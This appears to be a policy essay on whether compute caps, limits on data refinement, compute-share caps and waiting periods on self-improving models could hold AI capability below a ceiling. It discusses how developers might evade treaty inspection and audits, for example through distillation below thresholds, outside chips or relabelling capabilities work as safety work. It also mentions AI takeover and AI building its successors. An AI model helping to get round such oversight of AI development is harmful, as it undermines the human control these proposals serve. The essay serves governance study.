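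Even if a cap counted every operation, some operations would add more capability than others. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, an early reasoning model that was probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on the GPQA Diamond science questions and o1-high scored 77%, though the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Epoch AI judges that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. A developer at the cap could therefore gain a lot by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

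### Data remains after the compute is spent

Anyone can copy and reuse a refined dataset without repeating the computation that helped produce it. Ten trillion tokens of plain text take up roughly 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. A cap introduced today would leave all existing refined datasets available, including those that would take more computation to produce than the cap allows.

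Existing data by itself offers only a limited gain, but refined data can keep accumulating, which is a larger problem for a cap. Suppose ten developers each use 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year to solve difficult problems and publish the solutions. After four years, anyone can train on solutions that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce, twenty times what the cap allows for a single model. R has kept growing although nobody has exceeded the limit on C.

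Model weights also outlast the compute that produced them, but regulators can deal with them more easily. The European Commission already counts the compute behind any existing weights that a new model starts from, while it exempts public synthetic data entirely. Under Aguirre's rule, the shared solutions would soon count as too much compute for any capped model to use, provided inspectors could recognise them. Recognising them may be impossible once people have copied the text and mixed it with other material.

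### How much compute new methods need

Better data and better model designs also depend on research, and researchers need compute to test their ideas. To estimate how much, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). The innovations include ways of processing data, changes to model design and more efficient use of chips. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it.

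Many of the compute totals were small. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips, which is 1/25,000 of the treaty's cap for a single run. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides training among many chips, required the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

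Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under various compute caps. A cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and governments would probably need to combine them with other measures, such as legal frameworks.

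The catalogue could understate or overstate the effect of a cap. It leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work that showed the methods still worked in larger models. It also counts every innovation equally, so the half that a cap would have ruled out could have mattered much more than the other half. But researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully and might look for different methods. Barnett doesn't cover post-training, where much of the recent progress has come from.

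The compute needed has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that required a significant amount. If that continues, the median requirement will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. A cap of that size on the total compute for a team's experiments might then slow progress noticeably. A cap on single training runs would have less effect, because Barnett's totals add up many runs.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested how much several known improvements help small models. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights for 50,000 steps each. For each improvement, they measured how many steps the modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final loss. A saving of 2 means it needed half as many steps, and a figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

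| Change | Saving at 50 million weights | Saving at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which keeps values inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode the positions of tokens | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention, a faster way to run attention on a chip | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

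(Attention is the operation by which a transformer relates tokens to one another. The last two methods make it cheaper.)

Sanderson and colleagues describe the first group as independent of compute, and conclude that hardware restrictions might slow progress but couldn't stop all of it. Yet the combined saving fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If it kept falling, these methods would add little to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. But two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and developers use such methods in much larger models.

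The figures for the last two methods also conflict with other results in the paper. At 110 million weights, both reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, which should mean a saving of at least 1 by the paper's definition. Their benefit at the larger size may therefore be greater than the table shows.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Henry Josephson (2025) estimates that improvements that need scale account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain from better algorithms, with the transformer and its variants contributing the most. He expects hardware controls to slow the discovery and testing of such advances. Tom Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, but Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s.

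The transformer fits both Barnett's account and Josephson's, since it took little compute to invent but was most useful in large training runs. A cap on compute might not prevent researchers from finding another idea like it, but would prevent them from using it at full scale.

Refining data may depend less on large experiments. Patel and Han were able to rank datasets using small training runs, though the ranking may not hold in large ones. Neither Sanderson and colleagues nor Josephson tested changes in data.

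### Whether compute limits research as a whole

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ for research labour and experimental compute, to test whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Its two models give opposite results. In the baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes. In the model that allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, σ is close to 0, as in the second toy formula, so extra researchers would achieve little without more compute.

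By September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, described those findings as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), published a month later, also treats a shortage of compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck but does not model it.

How laboratories spend their compute gives the bottleneck view some support. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. OpenAI evidently thought the experiments were worth paying for, but the estimate doesn't show how much progress it would have lost by running fewer of them.

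The strongest evidence against a compute bottleneck is Anthropic's acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that progress roughly doubled in speed after AI increased the supply of research labour, while the growth of compute did not accelerate. He thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, under which extra labour would have made almost no difference. He still thinks compute could plausibly become a bottleneck later. Progress may also depend on methods that work only in larger training runs, and more labour would not help with that.

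The toy formulas show why a doubling in the speed of progress doesn't settle whether research labour can make up for compute. Here R is research labour, C is compute for experiments, which is held fixed, and Q is the speed of progress. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic sped up 1.9-fold. Under the first formula, that would take 3.6 times as much labour, and speed would keep rising with the square root of labour. Under the second, no amount of labour would be enough. Under the third, it would take 19 times as much, and Anthropic would already be close to the maximum twofold speed-up. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its effective research labour grew, so the public evidence can't distinguish these cases.

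Davidson's conclusion also assumes that Anthropic's researchers didn't get much more compute for their experiments. If Tadepalli is right that they did, part of the doubling came from compute, and the evidence against a bottleneck is weaker.

AI systems that do research need compute to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A cap on a laboratory's total compute would therefore limit both its experiments and its use of AI researchers, even if one could replace the other. A cap on the size of each training run would limit neither the use of AI researchers nor experiments below the threshold, so much of the work on filtering and rewriting data could continue.

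Laboratories could measure how well labour makes up for compute by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests a cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers proved nearly as good as doubling both, even a compute cap that covered experiments would do little to slow the improvement of training data.

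## Sources of progress that the argument leaves out

Researchers, human or AI, improve training data, but they also design models, invent ways to train them and write the software that surrounds them. According to step 3 of the argument, nothing except compute and refined data matters enough to break a ceiling. One way to test this is to ask how much a developer's models could still improve if regulators froze its pretraining compute and its training text.

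### Model design and training methods

In Patel and Han's experiments, better model recipes alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 over six years. Those recipes concern pretraining, but developers have also found better ways to do reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cites a comparison of two reinforcement learning methods in which scores rose more than twice as steeply with compute under the newer one.

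This improvement grows with scale. If the slope doubles, a gain that used to need 100 times the compute needs only 10 times, and one that used to need 10,000 times needs only 100 times. A compute cap that covered reinforcement learning would therefore hold back much of the improvement's value. The comparison used far less compute than OpenAI's reasoning models did, and the slopes may differ at the larger scale.

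Some methods improve a model without further training. During reinforcement learning, developers save copies of the model's weights at intervals. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) describes a way to build new weights from these copies. The researchers tried it on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights and a programming model with 7 billion. The new weights performed better than the copies they came from, and on the DeepSeek and OLMo training runs they beat every saved copy the researchers had measured. A limit on training compute or data would not stop a developer from applying this method to old training runs, though nobody has shown that it helps the largest models.

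### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, had almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability and o1 scored 142.5. These figures come from Kaplan, as relayed in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-4.5 was better pretrained than o3, with a lower loss, but scored 137 against o3's 149. More training compute did not guarantee a better model either. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains, OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model.

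Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the gain from reasoning models as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. The analysts fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's models to their test scores. They used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed around ten times as much pretraining compute to match its reasoning successors on three science and mathematics tests. Those successors had probably used less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. A comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gave a central estimate of about ten times, but individual results ranged from 1 to 100 times.

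Outsiders have to guess which model each reasoning model came from, and the estimate for Claude depends on such a guess. The tests also favour reasoning models, because most of the tests have short answers that are easy to check. On about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones.

It matters for a ceiling whether these gains can continue while pretraining stands still. Pachocki's view that other techniques mostly harness intelligence from pretraining suggests that the gains would run out. Several experiments support him. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When the original model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once, and a single random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the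 time. Reinforcement learning had made the model reliable at problems it could already solve. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, reaches a similar conclusion. The largest gains came when the model learned to choose the best of several strategies already in its pretraining data, and the researchers saw no new strategies emerge.

A theoretical result points the same way. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that if training rewards only the final answer, improving substantially on the pretrained model can, in the worst case, take exponentially many attempts. To see how this can happen, suppose that a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. The chance of a complete solution is

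0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000

so the model would need about a million attempts to earn its first reward. If a checker could mark each step separately, about 40 attempts at single steps would be enough. A cap that counted the compute for these attempts would therefore restrict reinforcement learning most on problems far beyond the pretrained model's reach, at least where nobody can check partial progress.

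But the limit set by pretraining may be a long way off. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the researchers consider a modest but real gain in reasoning. Epoch AI notes that scaling up reinforcement learning has let models do tasks, including many that METR uses, that they could not do before with any amount of extra inference compute. Making a model more reliable can also be very valuable. A model that finds the right proof once in 64 tries is of little use without a checker, but one that finds it nearly every time can build longer proofs from it.

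Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then probably build still more capable ones, even under a cap on pretraining loss. This is their judgement, and they say it is unclear how far post-training depends on better pretraining. If they are right, freezing pretraining would not enforce any capability ceiling set below the level of a superhuman AI researcher.

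### More computation for each answer

Part of the gain from reasoning models comes from how much they write before they answer. In *How well does RL scale*, the philosopher Toby Ord separates this effect from that of the training itself. He finds that reinforcement learning notably improved the model at a fixed length of reasoning, but contributed much more by letting it make good use of reasoning about 30 times longer. Epoch AI instead divides the tenfold gain about equally, with roughly threefold from training and threefold from longer reasoning. The two accounts are closer than these figures suggest, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor even when not asked to think for longer, and Epoch AI's method credits the benefit of that extra text to training.

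In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times more compute to answer questions raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI warns against relying heavily on the slopes of these charts, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and the charts contain few points.

*Thomson* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. Its developers gave further training to Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested both versions with one pass per question and with a method that combines four. The average scores over four groups of tests were:

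| Model | One pass | Four passes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B as released | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| Thomson, after further training | 71.9 | 73.9 |

Extra computation added 6.1 points to the original model, and further training added 6.8. If the two gains were independent, the model with both would score 78.0, but it scored 73.9. Longer or repeated attempts and further training partly substitute for each other. The developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for the extra computation on every question.

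The argument's definition of compute includes running a model, so this kind of progress does not strictly contradict step 3, but it does under any regime that caps only training. The draft treaty's thresholds, for example, apply to training runs, so a developer could stay below them and use more computation per answer. A cap on the computation behind each answer would also have to fall over time. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

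### Non-model gains and the capability stack

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither pretraining nor standard post-training. They work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and their target is regulation that relies on testing a model before its release. They distinguish three kinds:

- Inference gain comes from more computation at the time of answering.
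- Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, fine-tuning for a narrow use, or scaffolding (software that breaks up a task and passes work between copies of the model).
- Asset gain comes from combining a model with restricted data, expertise or equipment that its developer did not have.

They expect three more sources to matter later. Robots could give models physical abilities, models could keep learning after release, and large numbers of interacting systems could do things together that no single one can. Continual learning would make a ceiling especially hard to enforce, because a model could exceed the ceiling after regulators had approved it. Most current models do not learn this way, partly because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones.

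Goemans and colleagues illustrate inference gain with a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used more computation through a technique called recursive self-aggregation. Their main example of systems gain is Google's Big Sleep, an agent built from a language model, a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw.

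It is harder to say how much tools and scaffolding add in general. In a 2023 study, Epoch AI and several partners surveyed improvements made after training, including tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning data. Most raised performance on the relevant tests as much as 5 to 30 times more pretraining compute would have, and none cost more than a tenth as much to set up as pretraining. The models studied were much weaker than current ones, and some of the techniques have since become part of ordinary training. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt judged that scaffolding had so far brought "extremely minimal gains" on general software engineering by autonomous systems. He thought it might matter more once AI systems constantly wrote new scaffolds for themselves and each other.

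Asset gain is the least well measured, because the governments that own the most valuable assets keep them secret. Goemans and colleagues cite a result from the same 2023 study in which a specialised dataset improved performance as much as 1,000 times more pretraining compute would have. Such a gain on one kind of task is little evidence of a gain in general ability. But a list of undisclosed software flaws could make a model far more dangerous in cyberattacks without changing its general ability. Even a complete ban on data refinement would not cover such a list if people compiled it, nor would it cover laboratory equipment or sensors.

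In a similar argument about moratoriums on building data centres, capability has six layers. The lower three are pretraining, post-training and the amount of computation used when a model runs. The upper three are the software harness that lets a model act as an agent, the instructions and documents it sees when it starts work, and external databases and services redesigned for AI agents. A moratorium restricts the lower three layers but barely affects the upper three, because improvements there consist mostly of text files and short programs that satellites cannot detect and anyone can copy.

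Some evidence suggests that the upper layers can still improve. In early results, giving an agent a written description of a workflow seems to raise its success rate by about 16 percentage points. Good checkers also help, as they do in training. With a reliable checker, a second attempt raises a success rate from 50% to 75% for at most about twice the cost. But the easiest improvements probably come first, and the total gain from all three upper layers might be closer to two- or threefold than tenfold. Developers also need computation to test their harnesses and prompts, and large teams of cooperating agents may not work well until the models improve.

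A related objection to Goemans and colleagues is that the underlying model still determines what any scaffold can achieve. Most of the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that non-model gains let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the highest level stays at the frontier. This is a good reply for regulators concerned with misuse, but it concedes much of the objection for a ceiling on the most capable systems. Scaffolding would threaten such a ceiling mainly if regulators had set it only slightly above what existing models can do. Goemans and colleagues add that complex scaffolds may bring larger gains to stronger models, in which case a ceiling near the frontier would need a wider margin.

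### Progress at a fixed pretraining loss

These gains overlap, as the Thomson results show, so adding them up would overstate the total. In November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated the combined effect of much of what happens after pretraining. He did the work at the research group Aether, in response to OpenAI's suggestion that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss.

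Ivanov took every open-weight reasoning model with a known base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, leaving out only DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. That gave him 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion weights. He measured the pretraining loss of each base model on text from after all the models' training data ended, so that none could have memorised it, and adjusted for the different ways in which models split text into tokens. He then fitted the formula

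ECI = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date of the finished model)

to the results. The constant c is the yearly rise in capability among models whose base models predict text equally well. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0, and the formula explained 90% of the variance in scores.

For comparison, Ivanov calculated how fast the best open-weight models had improved since reasoning models appeared. The answer was 13.3 points a year, with a 90% interval of 11.6 to 14.9. Dividing one rate by the other gives

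6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Progress at a fixed pretraining loss was therefore about half as fast as progress overall. The result hardly changed when he measured loss on web pages, computer code or a mixture of other text. It moved more when he used models from only one laboratory, but 52% stayed within the error bars of every such test.

If the same rates held under a cap on pretraining loss, a ceiling 20 points above the best open model would last about 2.9 years instead of 1.5. Ivanov concludes that such a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. He adds that this slowdown may still be worthwhile, or even the right amount.

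He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a cap left post-training and extra computation as the only ways to improve. Under such a cap, developers would move people and chips into post-training, which could speed up its progress. But the gains from post-training could shrink sooner if they depend on better pretraining, as *Select and Improve* suggests. Makers of open models can also train on the outputs of stronger closed models, which the leading laboratories cannot do, so part of the 6.9 points may come from catching up to those models.

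Holding loss fixed is also different from holding compute and data fixed. Ivanov did not hold the compute for reinforcement learning constant, so larger training runs may account for some of the rise, and a cap on total training compute would limit those runs. But his 6.9 points leave out improvements in model design that lower pretraining loss, which a developer could still make with frozen compute and text. The study is therefore good evidence that limiting pretraining alone would not keep capability under a ceiling, but weaker evidence about a regime that limits every use of compute.

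### How the two readings of refinement affect step 3

Whether step 3 survives depends mostly on how to classify reinforcement learning. The table compares a cap on training compute with a limit on refinement under each reading:

| Source of progress | Cap on all training compute | Refinement, narrow reading | Refinement, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model design and training methods | Partly limited | Not limited | Not limited |
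| Reinforcement learning | Limited in scale | Not limited | Mostly limited |
| More computation for each answer | Not limited | Not limited | Not limited |
| Tools and scaffolding | Not limited | Not limited | Not limited |
| Restricted data and equipment | Not limited | Not limited | Limited only where models prepare the data |

On the narrow reading, step 3 is false, because reasoning training brought a roughly tenfold gain that no limit on pretraining text would have stopped. A cap on total training compute would limit how far developers could scale up reasoning training, but they could keep improving their models for some time by shifting compute to it from pretraining.

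The broad reading brings most of reinforcement learning under the limit. Greenblatt's treatment of environments in the Redwood Research essay fits this reading. He counts environments that people build by hand as data, alongside pretraining text. When AI systems running at scale generate the environments, he thinks it reasonable to count that work as training compute. One of the two limits would apply in either case.

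The limit would still not cover better reinforcement learning algorithms, new model designs, scaffolding or restricted assets. If the gains from these stay as small as the available estimates suggest, step 3 is close to true for a ceiling well above today's models. At Patel and Han's rate, model design alone would take about 21 years to make up for a hundredfold shortfall in compute. For a ceiling just above today's models, step 3 remains doubtful even on the broad reading, because a better harness or longer reasoning might be enough to exceed that ceiling.

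The broad reading also requires a far more intrusive limit. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which uses of compute a slowdown should restrict. They found that the simplest definition that companies could not easily evade would count all work by AI companies as capabilities activities. They propose a narrower one so that companies can still do safety research and give outsiders access to their models, but they would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. Such a limit could affect much of a company's compute, since capabilities research and development takes up 66% of it in Larsen and Dean's illustration of a company under no restrictions.

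## What a limit on data refinement would involve

Westover and Sheffield struggle to define what a limit would cover because inspectors would have to judge the purpose of a piece of work. Compute raises fewer such questions because officials can count chips regardless of how their owners use them. Refined data is only text in a file, and the file may not show how it was made.

### Chips and data as things to regulate

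TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips and depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print their finest patterns. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and can be in only one place at a time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shows how much control these facts allow. The draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is closely related to the MIRI treaty and has the same training thresholds. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site. Governments would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

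Nobody could track data this way, because it is easy to copy and copying leaves the original in place. Refining data also looks like ordinary work. Search engines rank pages by quality, hospitals remove names from records, and publishers summarise articles, all with much the same software that an AI developer uses. This work becomes refinement of training data only when somebody trains a model on the result.

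Regulators therefore have to control refinement through something easier to see. They could watch the training runs that use the data, the researchers who invent better methods, the chips used for refining, or the models that write the text. Existing proposals include all four approaches.

### Inspecting data and restricting research

The annotated treaty covers training runs and researchers. A developer planning a run that needs advance approval would have to submit all its training code and give inspectors supervised access to all its data. The developer's government would log that access and protect the data against copying. The inspectors' agency could deny the run if it did not get enough access. If the agency did not answer within 30 days, which it could extend, the developer could go ahead. During training, inspectors could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it showed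 worrying abilities.

These rules would let inspectors see refined data but would not limit it. A developer could train on text written entirely by a model, as long as it showed inspectors the text and they approved the run.

The treaty's limits on FLOP also fail to cover much of data refinement. The treaty defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights. Reinforcement learning fits that definition, but using a finished model to rewrite web pages changes no weights, so those operations would not count towards the cap. Inspectors would monitor how large clusters use their chips, mainly to catch prohibited training. They could also slow the connections between chips, which hinders training but would hardly affect machines that each rewrite a separate set of documents.

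Distillation would often escape inspection altogether. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on 4 billion tokens, roughly what DeepSeek did with its largest Qwen student, takes about

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

for one pass through the data. This is less than a tenth of the 10²² FLOP below which the treaty requires no approval. A single H100 running at full speed could finish the job in nine days, and owners could keep single chips outside the declared sites.

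The rules on research go further. They list "data curation" and "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models, alongside network designs and training algorithms. Work on improving any of these methods would be restricted research if it would make models more capable or AI development more efficient. An international body would classify each kind of restricted research as either controlled, so researchers could do it under monitoring, or banned. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research.

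On this wording, the treaty would restrict better methods of refining data but not further use of existing ones. A developer could still run Nvidia's published pipeline on another ten trillion tokens. Restricting only better methods might be enough for filtering and rephrasing, whose gains seem to level off once developers have applied them well. It would restrain the search for checked solutions less, because a developer can apply a known method to harder and harder problems. The international body could interpret "improvement" to include new datasets, but it would then have to judge every large dataset that anyone compiled.

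National agencies would keep in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. International inspectors might interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they live and work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget to build a frontier model. Inspectors could plausibly watch that many people. But far more people can refine data, because a model with 1 billion weights is large enough to rephrase it and runs on a home computer.

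Governments have restricted knowledge before, with uneven results. American law has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, and officials have issued hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case as moot, so the courts never settled whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech. A ban on publishing ways to clean web text would raise the same legal question, and the danger used to justify it would be much less obvious.

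### A cap on the share of compute

Larsen and Dean would limit data refinement by restricting how companies use the chips it runs on. AI companies would log every job on their chips, separate capabilities work from everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures. Capabilities work would then be capped at a share of each company's compute, such as 15%.

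Larsen and Dean's definition explicitly includes "data generation or filtering", along with training and experiments. It also covers data that a company produces as a by-product of other work. In their example, a company spends 2% of its compute answering customers and later trains on those answers, either directly or after paraphrasing them. The logs would record which answers feed into training. Almost everything in the broad reading of refinement would therefore count, as long as the company did it on its own chips.

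But a cap on compute barely restrains work that uses little compute. Suppose a company owns the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and runs them at 40% of their rated speed. They perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so a cap of 15% would allow 1.9 × 10²⁶. Rewriting ten trillion tokens with an 8-billion-weight model takes 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a thousandth of that allowance. Westover and Sheffield regard activities that need little computation as negligible, so it matters little to them how a definition classifies such activities. That is reasonable for most research but risky for filtering, where a small classifier can change the value of a whole dataset. A company under the cap would probably keep all its filtering and rewriting and cut back on experiments and reinforcement learning, which use much more compute.

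The cap would also loosen as the company bought chips. In the same example, research takes 64% of compute before the cap and the reused customer answers bring the total to 66%. Cutting 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold reduction. If the company's total compute tripled each year, the capped share would be back at its original absolute size after

ln(4.4) / ln(3) ≈ 1.3 years

This fits the proposal's purpose, which is delay. Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap to gain about a year. They think this is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

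### Waiting periods

A different approach limits which models may help with research. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement. The law would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The 14-day delay could also grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

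Whether the waits cover data generation depends on how one reads two sentences that don't mention it. Häggström (2026) quotes both in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The law would bar developers from using a new model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". The natural reading covers data generation, because writing training data for a successor enhances its capabilities. Anthropic's own promise is narrower, because it applies to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", and a company could describe a routine run of data generation as production, not research. Amodei counts writing code to filter data among the mundane tasks that AI has done at Anthropic for years. He wants to draw the line somewhere between such tasks and AI that builds its own successor, and data generation falls between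 the two.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a rule under which a developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of days afterwards, the developer could use that model internally only for safety testing. This would stop the model from writing data for its successor during that time, and it would leave less room for argument than other versions because nobody would have to define data generation. The rule would not stop reinforcement learning, because further training of the same weights does not count as internal use.

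SB 27, a Californian bill introduced on 8 December 2026, combines a waiting period with a cap on the share of compute used for research. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the waiting period would run from the developer's last change to a model's weights. Until it ended, the developer could not use the model's output to materially improve the design or training processes of frontier models. This restriction comes closer than Amodei's wording to naming synthetic data, but a court would still have to decide whether "training processes" include the training data.

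Both of the bill's mechanisms cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a gap that matters especially for refinement. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, a fourteenth of the threshold, and most of the rewriting models in published experiments are no larger than that. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption because they expect that a newly trained model below the threshold could already beat the older, larger models that would be available under a several-month wait.

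How much any wait slows progress depends on what developers can do with the previous model. Two analyses have estimated the delay, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*:

| Length of the wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
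|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | not given | not given | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | not given |

The two analyses agree closely, but both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and his estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Gould and Bostock say the delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

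The loss might be even smaller for refinement. If Niklaus and colleagues' results hold at larger scale, a newer model helps little with rephrasing. It should help more with writing new material and solving problems the previous model could not, and a wait would delay that work. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested a much longer wait, with only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier available for research.

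Delaying the training run achieves even less if research continues in the meantime. Lifland estimates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The developer can keep improving the data for the postponed run during those weeks.

### Objections and replies

Restricting data work would harm efforts to make models safer, because developers use the same techniques to filter out dangerous material, remove private information and train models to be honest. Each proposal addresses this with some kind of exemption. Under the annotated treaty, a 15-member council could exempt safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles by a two-thirds vote. Larsen and Dean would let safety research expand, and in their example the share of compute for non-capabilities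 research rises from 4% to 11%.

An exemption for safety work would give companies a way round the limit. A classifier that removes instructions for making weapons and one that removes badly written pages can share all their code and differ only in their training examples, so a company could describe both as safety work. Lifland and colleagues propose a rule that avoids judging motives. Companies would have to devote perhaps 25% of their compute to safety work and publish all the code and outputs from it, with limited exceptions. A company would then gain little advantage from disguising capabilities research as safety work, because its rivals would get the results too. This works well for research code but much less well for data, because a ceiling has to hold for everybody and publishing a refined dataset lets everybody train on it.

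IFP, an American think tank, would reduce the harm by making any slowdown conditional. Governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and set thresholds. They would give a company incentives to move resources into safety research or into spreading the use of AI only after it passed a threshold. Ordinary data work would continue undisturbed until then, but after that it would again be hard to tell harmful refinement from useful refinement.

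Weak verification is a harder problem. Larsen and Dean concede that companies could evade their basic method if they tried, but believe that extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. That might be tolerable for measuring a company's total research effort, but dozens of the rewriting jobs described above would fit within an error of that size. Larsen and Dean are particularly worried about companies that misclassify work or do it on outside chips. Refinement is well suited to outside chips because laboratories already buy data from specialist firms, and a supplier could do all the rewriting before delivering the text.

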